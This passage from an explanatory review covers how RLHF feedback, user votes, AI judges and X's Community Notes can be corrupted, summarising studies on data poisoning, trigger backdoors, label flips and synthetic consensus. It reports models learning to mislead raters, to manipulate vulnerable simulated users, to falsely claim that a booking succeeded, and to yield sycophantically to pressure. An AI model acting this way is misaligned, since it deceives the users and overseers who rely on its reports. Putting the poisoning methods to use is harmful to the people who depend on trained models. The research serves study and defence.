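A later check of the code casts doubt on whether normal RLHF would have had these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models for the story task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the story. These reward models could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The model being trained received only the beginning of each story, and in about 86 to 88% of cases that excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

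Chandna and colleagues reran the training with a reward based on Arena votes. With roughly the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave it and the reward model the full story, and had Llama reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but not all of the original pattern, because even without the full stories, the newer model's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

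They did not repeat the experiment with human raters or retrain the reward model that had learned from judgments of similar arguments. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its prompts had been cut short. A limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense code, which would be harder for raters to read. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, since people who are short of time can't check everything either, but the original paper does not mention this.

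The measurements of the human raters are still valid. People who had the story in front of them made more mistakes after a model had trained against a judge that couldn't check its claims. But the correction removes the reason to expect this from every RLHF run. Training produced more correct answers when the reward model could recognise them. When it couldn't, the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing. A reward model trained on raters who share an error is in a similar position on that topic. If nearly all the raters believe that microwave ovens destroy vitamins, their labels won't reward true answers about microwaves and will to some extent reward good arguments for the myth.

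Larger and newer models can also persuade large numbers of people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), whom Wu cites, had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. The participants were reporting their political opinions, not labelling responses, but the experiment shows that one model can move many people who never meet towards the same view.

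### Approval from users

Flattery takes less skill than a false argument. Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed existing preference labels and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. In a separate test, they found that people sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a misconception to one that corrected it. Wen and colleagues point out that this test used responses from a model explicitly instructed to deceive. It therefore shows what raters will accept, but not how often ordinary training produces such responses. The analysis of existing labels does not have that problem. The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues implies that even a slight preference for agreement can grow under optimisation.

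Williams, Carroll and others (2024) trained language models on approval from users simulated by another language model, in tasks such as booking a trip or giving personal advice. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users. For example, one claimed that a booking had succeeded when it had not. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

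A developer could easily miss this behaviour. If 2% of users are vulnerable, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 50 conversations contains none of them. Taking the average or median of all users' feedback wouldn't help, because the model has learned to treat vulnerable users differently, and the feedback in their conversations comes only from them. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using AI judges to filter out bad responses. Both measures helped in some situations but led to subtler manipulation in others.

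The main weakness of this study is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided how many were vulnerable and what they would reward, so the result shows what a model can learn from such users but not how many real people are like them. Chandna and colleagues think the danger is greater with feedback from users than with labels from paid annotators, and maintain that it has already occurred in deployed systems. One likely example is the sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

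### Showing raters an AI's suggestion

Developers can save money by having an AI model suggest labels for people to approve or change. Every rater then sees advice from the same source, as in the example of the popular health channel. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time on their own, the AI is right 80% of the time, and on half of the comparisons a rater accepts its suggestion without thinking.

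| | One rater | Majority of 101 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 60% right | 98% right |
| With suggestions | 70% right | 80% right |

The AI's suggestions make individual labels more accurate but the majority vote less accurate, because the majority is now right almost exactly when the AI is. A developer who collects one label per pair and checks the labels individually would see an improvement, but might not notice that raters now make their remaining errors on the same questions. An attacker who corrupted the AI's suggestions would not need to recruit any raters.

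How often people accept suggestions without thinking will depend on the task and the pay. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) argues that AI can either supplement a person's own reasoning or replace it, which it calls "cognitive surrender". In its experiments, people could consult an AI assistant on trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Their answers were more accurate than unaided answers when the assistant was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Comparing two chatbot responses is a different task, but a rater who has already judged dozens of pairs that morning has at least as much reason to accept what is already on the screen.

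Wu's swapped trials resemble this situation, because the page presented a choice that was already made and people seldom challenged it. But they had been told that the choice was their own, so a label that openly comes from a machine might get more scrutiny. It is safer to record the person's choice before revealing the AI's, as in the hybrid method that Berger and colleagues studied, because this keeps the two judgments separate. This takes more work, since the person has to judge every pair from scratch.

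### AI judges in place of people

Replacing the raters with AI models would avoid boredom and fatigue, but AI judges can also be swayed. Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of responses from the same dataset. Each model chose the response it judged better and explained why. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model as if it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate.

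Nine of the models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. A model can correct such a mistake by rereading the conversation, which still contains its earlier answer. To see how much this helped, Wu repeated the test with earlier answers that gave only the letter of the model's choice, without an explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also did significantly worse. Six models still corrected the mistake nearly every time.

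Open pressure was far more effective. Wu acknowledged the model's real choice but told it that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. The figure excludes the other two models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement in their tests. Many models that could correctly recall their choice still abandoned it under this pressure.

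People often disagree about these pairs, so a judge may be right to reconsider a doubtful choice. But Wu always argued for whichever response the model had rejected and gave no reasons, so the models were responding to the pressure itself. Wu also reports that false statements about a model's choice worked better when its preference was weak. Wu counts a preference as weak if the model had disagreed with the original human label, though a model can disagree confidently.

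People don't normally argue with an AI judge after it gives its verdict, so the results are more relevant to a developer who reviews the judge's decisions and challenges those that look wrong. If the developer makes the same mistake as the raters, the judge will probably adopt it instead of exposing it. The writer of a response being judged could also include remarks meant to influence the verdict, but Wu did not test this.

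Asking one AI judge about the same pair many times adds little information, and none if it always gives the same answer. Models from different companies should do better if they make different mistakes. The fifteen models in Wu's study varied greatly in how they reacted to a false statement about their choice, which is somewhat encouraging. But most of them were susceptible to open pressure, so a panel of these models could have given in almost unanimously.

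Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, one of them correct, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A developer who replaces weak judges with more accurate ones may therefore end up with judges whose errors are more alike.

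## Experiments that train models on planted false feedback

Researchers who plant false feedback know exactly which labels are false, so they can compare a model trained with those labels to one trained without them. In most of these experiments, the attacker can edit the training data or write the responses that raters compare. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker only the powers of an ordinary chatbot user, who decides what to ask and whether to give the answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model writes every answer, so the attacker must get it to make a false claim before upvoting that claim.

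For the 2026 version of the study, researchers from MIT and IBM put together 2,000 examples of feedback. The attacker supplied 200, and the other 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, using KTO, a method that makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely.

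One of the false claims was that an animal called a wag exists. When given a choice between a statement describing the animal and one saying it was not real, the model chose the description 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time after, or 65% with a stronger version of the attack. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the change.

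Hillel and colleagues also planted plausible but false financial headlines. Before training, the model already chose these 34% of the time, because small models often make things up when asked about markets. After training, it chose them 80.7% of the time, and still did so 73% of the time when there were only 100 false votes among 10,000 honest ones.

Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the model no longer reliably chose the right answer, but not that it favoured the wrong one. The 65% and 73% figures are better evidence that it favoured the wrong answer.

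### Forced choices and open answers

The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are the kind people usually ask chatbots. Models trained on 1,000 to 5,000 examples kept giving their original answers about wags and the financial news, even when up to 40% of the examples were false. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them false, the planted claims appeared in only 16% of answers.

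Computer code was an exception. With the standard 200 false votes in 2,000, a planted security flaw appeared in 60% of the model's answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it already does than to replace what it has learned with a new concept. The flaw was a common bad programming habit that would already have appeared in the code the model was trained on.

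They also tested an attacker who could put false answers directly into the training data. With the same 10% share, the model then chose the falsehood in 97% of forced choices and stated it in 93% of open answers. Limiting the attacker to prompts and votes therefore made the attack much weaker. This may be because the limited attacker's conversations looked unlike ordinary questions, and the model learned to state the falsehood mainly in similar conversations.

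The effect was also weaker with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on pairs of responses, than with KTO. The corresponding figures were 11% for forced choices and 5% for open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these comparable to the KTO results, but 11% is far below the 65% seen with KTO. The DPO test shows at most that the weakness is not unique to KTO.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between the responses models favor and the ones they write. After DPO training with 10% of the pairs poisoned, models assigned a higher probability to the planted kind of response than to the other response in the pair, but this preference carried over only partly to the responses they wrote themselves.

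The models in *LLM Hypnosis* were small, and the researchers could not test the safeguards of commercial systems. In their one test on a frontier model, GPT-5, a user could get it to write a false statement, but the test did not show that votes would then teach the model that statement. Their main experiments let one user supply a tenth of all the feedback. A company could prevent that by limiting how many votes it accepts from each account, although an attacker with many accounts could get round the limit. The greatest dilution they report is 100 other votes for each false one, and 100 false votes among a million would be diluted about 100 times further.

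### Why honest votes may not cancel false ones

Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of false votes and much less on their share of the total. They hypothesize that each vote pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and that the false votes all push the same way. An honest vote about a pasta recipe would push in a direction almost unrelated to wags, so it couldn't cancel the false votes.

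Suppose each of 100 false votes pushes the model one unit towards believing in wags. Each of 10,000 honest votes about other subjects also pushes it 0.02 units as a side effect, as often towards the belief as away from it. These side effects mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net push of about 2 units (0.02 × √10,000), compared with 100 from the false votes. If the honest votes all pushed away from the belief, they would add up to 200 units and outweigh the false votes. Honest votes with tiny individual effects can therefore overcome false feedback, but only if enough of those effects push against the false belief.

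This is another form of the local share problem, because the attacker casts about 1% of the votes in the pool but all of the votes about wags. Hillel and colleagues inferred this explanation from their results and did not measure the pushes. Adding honest votes about the wag would test it. If the explanation is right, those votes should weaken the attack much more than the same number of honest votes about recipes.

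*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proved something similar for a simple class of models trained with DPO. In these models, reversing a given label always changes the training signal by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the model has learned so far, so the changes from several reversals add up. The combined effect of 100 reversals of equal strength is 100 times that of one if they all point the same way, but only 10 times if they point in completely unrelated directions. Coordination can therefore make 100 false labels up to ten times as powerful, and this advantage grows with the number of labels.

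### Random flips in a reward model

*Aligning to Illusions* tests the effect of corrupting labels without coordination. Wu took 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot responses, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Wu then tested both models on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score difference between the better and worse response. Halving the larger model's took 32.6%. But the smaller model's accuracy, the percentage of test pairs on which it gave the human choice the higher score, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell by 17.4 points with 50% flipped, when the labels no longer contained any information.

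Accuracy doesn't reflect the damage because it depends only on which response scores higher, not by how much. If 80% of honest labels favour response A, the fitted score difference is 1.39. After 10% random flips, 74% of labels favour A and the difference is 1.05. After 30% flips, 62% favour A and the difference is 0.49. The difference has shrunk by almost two-thirds, but A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair remains perfect.

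The flips also changed which response scored higher in many pairs. Optimising more strongly would not correct this, although it could compensate if every score difference shrank by the same proportion. With 10% flips, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from its clean counterpart. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and about 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably happen between any two training runs. But a model's rankings can change on one pair in nine with little change in accuracy, and those pairs could all concern the same subject.

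Wu also used the reward models to select responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and a reward model trained on unflipped labels scored the selected response. Selection by a clean reward model raised that score by 0.335. Selection by a model trained with 50% of labels flipped did not raise it, yet that model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought that selection was working. The model's scores had also come to depend on response length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

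Wu's reward models were much smaller than the ones companies use, and the larger of the two tolerated more errors, so a commercial model might tolerate more still. Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the original labels were already wrong, so the 16% and 33% figures count only the extra errors.

### Flips on close comparisons

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. Flipping the clear comparisons left most of the reward signal intact, but flipping the close ones nearly destroyed it in both models. After the close flips, the smaller model disagreed with its clean counterpart on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after the clear flips and 44% after half of all labels were flipped at random.

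This is surprising because a wrong label on a clear comparison looks like the worse mistake. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close comparisons. A slight nudge from an interface or a campaign is also most likely to change a rater's mind on these comparisons. Wu reversed every close label, which a real nudge would not do, so the experiment probably overstates the damage from an ordinary interface fault.

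Wu could detect these errors, but only with resources that developers usually lack. A test using five training runs found evidence of corruption at every level, including 10%. A simpler test, which compared one suspect model with one clean model at a time, detected 10% flips in 64% of comparisons and higher levels every time. Obtaining a clean model requires labels the developer already trusts.

A test set held out from the pool's own labels is not enough to detect an error the raters share, because the test labels will contain it too. A reward model that learns the error will score higher on the test than one that learns the truth.

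### Earlier attacks on preference data

Most attacks from 2023 and 2024 planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes one called RankPoison, in which a malicious rater reversed preference labels so that the trained model gave unusually long answers after a trigger. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added preference pairs in which the preferred response mentioned a chosen name favourably or unfavourably.

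In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models. They poisoned 3% of a preference dataset to make the models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration after a trigger. On average, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in a model with nine billion parameters and by 82 points in one with fourteen billion. Size alone did not explain the difference, since larger models were more vulnerable in one family but less vulnerable in another.

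A second experiment used reversed labels to make models less helpful or less honest after a trigger. Helpfulness fell much more than honesty. A version of DPO designed to cope with random labelling errors gave almost no protection, with an average attack success score of 28.6, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. Corrections for random errors assume that the errors have no pattern, which isn't true of errors planted by an attacker.

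Fu and colleagues found that the effect could also spread beyond its original trigger. They reversed labels on prompts marked with the years 2024 and 2025 but not on those marked 2022 and 2023. The resulting models were also much less helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027. A developer who removed the exact trigger from future prompts might therefore leave much of the problem in place.

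These experiments are more relevant to a dishonest data supplier than to a group of users who can only vote, because the attackers could change prompts in the dataset and often also write the winning response. Hillel and colleagues' attacker could write prompts but not responses, and the attack caused errors on ordinary questions without any trigger.

### Labels chosen for their effect

More recent work has studied attackers who choose which labels to reverse. *SAFER* (2025) reversed the labels on between 0.5% and 5% of a reward model's training pairs, choosing pairs especially relevant to safety. The model became worse at judging safety but remained nearly as good at judging ordinary chat, so an overall quality score could easily fail to reveal such an attack.

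An attack can also look harmless because each part fails when tested alone. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the examples that a model first learns to imitate and the preference labels used later in training, separately and together. Reversing 5% of the reward model's labels had little effect by itself. Poisoning only the examples planted a behaviour, but clean preference training then almost entirely suppressed it. The behaviour survived when the researchers poisoned both stages.

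DPO was easier to attack in the same study. Reversing 2% of the preference labels was enough on its own to make a small model show the planted behaviour every time the trigger appeared. Hillel and colleagues had found DPO harder to influence than KTO, but their attacker used no trigger and could vote only on answers that the model had written. The training method alone is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a system is.

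Yang and colleagues studied how few preference labels an attacker must reverse to move a trained model to a chosen target, and proved conditions under which reversing a given number of labels cannot succeed. In one test on real preference data, reversing 7 of 50 labels (14%) moved the trained model close to the target. The dataset was tiny, and the researchers had constructed the test so that a solution existed. Their theorem applies exactly only to the simple class of models they studied.

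Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) later used the same mathematics to build a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The developer discards or gives less weight to the pairs whose reversal could do the most damage, without trying to identify the false labels. An attacker can't make a pair look harmless by flipping its label, because the potential damage depends on how much the two responses differ, and flipping doesn't change that.

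Even when nobody attacks, the defence discards honest labels that the model could have learned from. It also requires an upper limit on the number of false labels, much as corruption-robust methods need to know the corrupted fraction in advance. A developer that discards 500 of 10,000 pairs as a precaution when there was no attack loses 5% of its data, chosen from the pairs with the most influence on training.

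Wu found that flips on close comparisons did the most damage, while this defence discards pairs whose responses are very different. The two findings are compatible because "close" refers to score and "different" refers to content. Two very different poems, for example, can be equally good, and a reversed label on such a pair could matter for both reasons.

| Kind of corruption | What the researchers did | Result |
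|---|---|---|
| Random | Wu flipped 10% of labels at random | Accuracy fell by 0.9 points |
| Random | Wu flipped about 16% or 33%, depending on the model | The average score difference halved |
| Targeted | Wu flipped the closest 30% of comparisons | The reward signal almost disappeared |
| Targeted | *SAFER* reversed 0.5 to 5% of labels, chosen for safety | Safety judgments got worse, while chat largely held up |
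| Coordinated | Hillel and colleagues cast about 1% of votes for false news | The model chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% |
| Coordinated | Sanderson and colleagues poisoned two training stages | The planted behaviour survived, though neither part worked alone |

The studies used different models and measured different outcomes, so the table cannot show how many random flips have the same effect as one coordinated vote. In the last two rows, one person or team planned all the false data. A group of volunteers following the same instructions could produce the same votes, but nobody in these experiments had to recruit or organise such a group.

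### Count or share

An attack on pooled feedback becomes harder as a service grows if it requires a fixed share of the feedback, but not if it requires a fixed number of false votes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number mattered rather than the share for text that models learn to predict. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. In every case 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

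Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they trained an existing model on examples of how to respond. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, with a threshold of roughly 750 to 1,000.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite. They trained models on text that gave them a hidden fondness for a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered. A similar result holds in theory for some attacks on preference data. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many false comparisons an attacker must add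 to force a model to adopt a chosen policy. According to Yang and colleagues, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

PoisonBench found that each equal increase in the poisoned share of the data multiplied the planted mentions by roughly the same factor. Fu and colleagues varied the share within a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples rose too, and the results can't show whether the share or the number matters.

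The results are easier to reconcile if what matters is whether the clean data contradict the false lesson. Clean text almost never contains a secret trigger, so adding more of it does not teach the model to respond normally to the trigger. A general fondness for Catholicism affects many ordinary answers, so each clean answer may weaken it a little. Yang and colleagues' mathematics also fits this explanation. The minimum number of reversals depends on how strongly the honest labels oppose the attacker's target, so honest labels on unrelated subjects do not raise it. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

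If it is right, a campaign needs a large share of the labels on a subject that thousands of honest raters also judge, but only enough labels for the model to learn from when the subject is an invented animal or an obscure local candidate. Of these studies, only *LLM Hypnosis* measured the effect of the count using votes on a model's own answers, and it used at most about 10,000 examples.

Clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written under an instruction to answer in German. Every prompt for these lists included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean lists from prompts without the name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

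The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. The clean lists show that it doesn't go with the task. For this to work, the clean data must resemble the poisoned data, and unrelated examples weakened the effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

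Clarke and colleagues used examples for the model to imitate rather than votes, so the effect may not occur with thumbs-up clicks. But the effect is a problem for a developer who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a small test model on it alone. In the German experiment, that check would have found nothing wrong with the 5,000 lists.

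## Community Notes under simulated and real manipulation

Researchers supplied the false feedback in the training experiments. Community Notes lets researchers study a working pool of volunteers, because X publishes the system's code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Anyone, including people who want to manipulate the system, can add or remove ratings in a copy of the data and calculate which notes X would have shown.

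Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. X chooses which notes to show with a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards agreement among people who usually disagree. If X showed every note that most raters liked, the political side with more raters could decide what appeared.

### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

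The algorithm assumes that each rating is roughly the sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average across all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who calls almost everything helpful, and i_n is the note's quality. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n, and is positive when the two match and negative when they are opposed.

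The algorithm has no direct information about what raters believe. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings at once, so people who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), these numbers mostly follow political leaning, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it. A note needs a quality score above about 0.40 to be shown.

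The table shows how the same four people could rate two notes. Three have a viewpoint of −1 and one has a viewpoint of 1. The average and each rater's leniency are both 0.17, a typical value for each on X. Subtracting both from a "helpful" rating leaves 0.66 for quality and viewpoint to explain, and subtracting them from a "not helpful" rating leaves −0.34.

| | Three left-leaning raters | Right-leaning rater | Helpful ratings | Quality score |
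|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | All helpful | Not helpful | 3 of 4 | 0.16 |
| Note B | Two helpful, one not | Helpful | 3 of 4 | 0.49 |

Finding a note's quality amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the line's height at viewpoint zero is the note's quality. For note A, the line falls from 0.66 on the left to −0.34 on the right and passes through 0.16 in the middle. Another hundred helpful ratings from left-leaning raters would not move the line. Note B has the same number of helpful ratings, but they come from both sides, so its line is much flatter and its quality is high enough for it to pass.

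This example leaves out a penalty that pulls all the values towards zero. The penalty on quality is five times as strong as the one on viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint when it can. The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. If the penalty had the same effect as five extra ratings of zero, a note that everyone on both sides liked would score 0.33 after five ratings, 0.44 after ten and 0.63 after a hundred.

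The threshold of 0.40 is hard to reach. Without the penalty, and with equal numbers of raters on each side, a note would need about 74% helpful ratings to reach it. In X's data up to January 2025, nearly 60% of all ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had helpful status, and 88% were still waiting for more ratings or for agreement.

### Imitating agreement between opponents

The algorithm gives little weight to one-sided support, so a manipulator can't succeed just by creating many similar accounts. But it infers a rater's viewpoint entirely from her past ratings. If a group's accounts have varied enough histories, they look like a cross-section of the public, and their joint support for a note looks like agreement between people with opposing views. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, call this synthetic consensus. They studied it on a copy of X's data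 and did not manipulate any notes on the live site.

Selvam and colleagues simulated adding 100 accounts, which ended up with viewpoint scores spread between about −0.4 and 0.4. They then calculated how many well-placed ratings would lift real notes above the threshold, using notes less than two weeks old because X locks a note's status after that.

| Note's score beforehand | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift, with viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Share with viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
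|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (not yet good enough to show) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

According to the paper's headline figure, fewer than ten ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median. This assumes a range of viewpoints that exists among real contributors but is wider than the simulated accounts reached. Within the range they reached, the figure is 7.0%. An attack of this size could lift many mediocre notes, but not those that raters had clearly rejected.

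Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating a note would cost $30.50. Ten accounts would each need a phone number at $3 a month, and the labor for ten ratings would cost about 50 cents in total. Accounts must also be at least six months old, but the estimate doesn't include any cost for the wait. Using the same accounts on many notes would lower the cost per note but make the group easier to detect.

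These figures apply only to the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, though this adds little protection against accounts that already appear to be on both sides. Once a note is public, it also attracts honest ratings, which may get it hidden again. However, the calculation added one rating at a time, choosing the most effective one each time, and a better-planned combination might need fewer ratings.

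Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern on the same team. They know the system well and reported a weakness in their own product. But they also designed the remedy, which X deployed before the paper appeared, so an independent test would be valuable.

### When a "not helpful" rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also proved that marking a note as not helpful can raise its score. Suppose ten left-leaning people have rated a note, five with a viewpoint of −0.6 and five with a viewpoint of −0.4. If three people in each group found the note helpful and two did not, the line through their ratings is flat and the quality score is 0.26.

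Then someone much further to the left, at −1, rates the note as not helpful. The best-fitting line now drops on the far left, so it tilts and rises towards the right. At a viewpoint of zero, where the algorithm reads off the note's quality, the line is at 0.66. The penalties would make the increase in quality smaller, but it could still happen.

The tilted line implies that right-leaning people would like the note, although none of them has rated it. The effect occurs only when the existing raters have similar viewpoints and the new rater is more extreme in the same direction. Selvam and colleagues call it "arguably an undesirable property". X would not show this note anyway, because no one on the right has rated it helpful.

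### Checking scores against solicited ratings

X could make manipulation more expensive by raising the threshold or checking identities more strictly, but this would delay good notes or exclude honest contributors. Selvam and colleagues prefer random sampling. If X let only a random 1% of contributors rate each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same number in the sample. In their example, the group would need 1,000 accounts instead of ten, and its phone costs would rise from $30 to $3,000. Random assignment protects paid labelling for the same reason.

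Strict sampling would also discard most honest ratings, so X lets everyone rate any note but calculates a second score from only the ratings it requested through notifications or the Needs Your Help tab. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X does not show the note. A group that seeks out a note can still raise the note's ordinary score, but it can affect the second score only through members X happens to ask.

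The hundredfold increase in cost applies to a truly random sample. Solicited ratings only approximate one, because contributors choose whether to respond, and a determined group might respond more often than other people. The check also can't correct an error that honest raters on both sides share, because both scores will contain it.

As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check can only stop a note from being shown, so it doesn't help a good note that a group has marked down. They found that a handful of ratings could also push many displayed notes back below the threshold, although X makes this a little harder by sometimes letting a displayed note fall to 0.39 before removing it.

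### Raters who mark down helpful notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) mainly studied suppression in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about as many ratings per note and per rater as on X. They gave each note a true quality and viewpoint, so they knew which notes the algorithm should publish.

The algorithm made mistakes even when all raters were honest. In a small test where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication. With ratings as sparse as those on X, it missed 30 to 40%, or more than 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. Many of the mistakes involved borderline notes. In the simulation without manipulation or polarisation, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published.

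Truong and colleagues then made some raters hostile. These raters judged poor notes honestly but reversed their ratings of notes good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The hostile raters had not coordinated, but they all gave the same kind of false rating.

In another version, the hostile raters marked down helpful notes only if the notes had a particular political slant. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note with that slant and left the others almost unaffected. A hostile share of between 5% and 19% was enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the raters were and whose notes they chose to rate.

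The algorithm has a filter that is supposed to remove such people by discarding raters whose judgments match the final status of notes less than two-thirds of the time. When few raters were hostile, the filter removed most of them. When more than about 12% were hostile, they changed the status of so many notes that their own ratings looked accurate, and the filter kept them. Even when the filter caught many coordinated raters, most of the people it removed were honest.

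Truong and colleagues got much the same results with the filter switched off, so it can't be the main cause of the breakdown, though they partly blame it.

A simpler reason is the high threshold, which keeps out bad notes but also makes good ones easier to block. If a note needs 74% helpful ratings and 90% of honest raters on both sides like it, hostile raters can block it once they make up about 18% of those who rate it. Under a simple majority vote, they would need 44%. If only 80% of honest raters like the note, 7.5% is enough to block it at the 74% threshold.

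Bridging can give a small group even more power if one side has few raters. Suppose 90 left-leaning and ten right-leaning people rate a note that they all find helpful. If six of the ten on the right, or 6% of all raters, falsely rate it unhelpful, the score falls from 0.66 to 0.36 before any penalty, and X won't show the note.

### Why the two studies' numbers differ

| | Selvam and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
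|---|---|---|
| What the manipulators want | To get a chosen note shown | To stop helpful notes from being shown |
| Notes and ratings | Real ones from X, with simulated ratings added | All simulated, to resemble those on X |
| Manipulators | Accounts with varied histories and well-chosen viewpoints | Randomly chosen raters, honest about other notes |
| What the study counts | Extra ratings on one note | Share of all raters |
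| Safeguards left out | Those outside the core formula | Nearly all, except the filter for unreliable raters |
| Main result | Fewer than ten ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median | About 12% of raters broke the system, and 5 to 20% could suppress targeted notes |

The results are closer than they look. Notes in Truong and colleagues' simulation averaged 92 ratings, so if 12% of raters were hostile, a typical note received about 11 hostile ratings, close to the ten or so that Selvam and colleagues considered.

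The studies differ much more in how many people the manipulation would need. Truong and colleagues' hostile raters came across notes at random and marked down every good one. A campaign would need about 138,000 members to make up 12% of the 1.15 million people who had rated notes on X by June 2025. A group targeting one note needs far fewer, because its members can all go directly to it.

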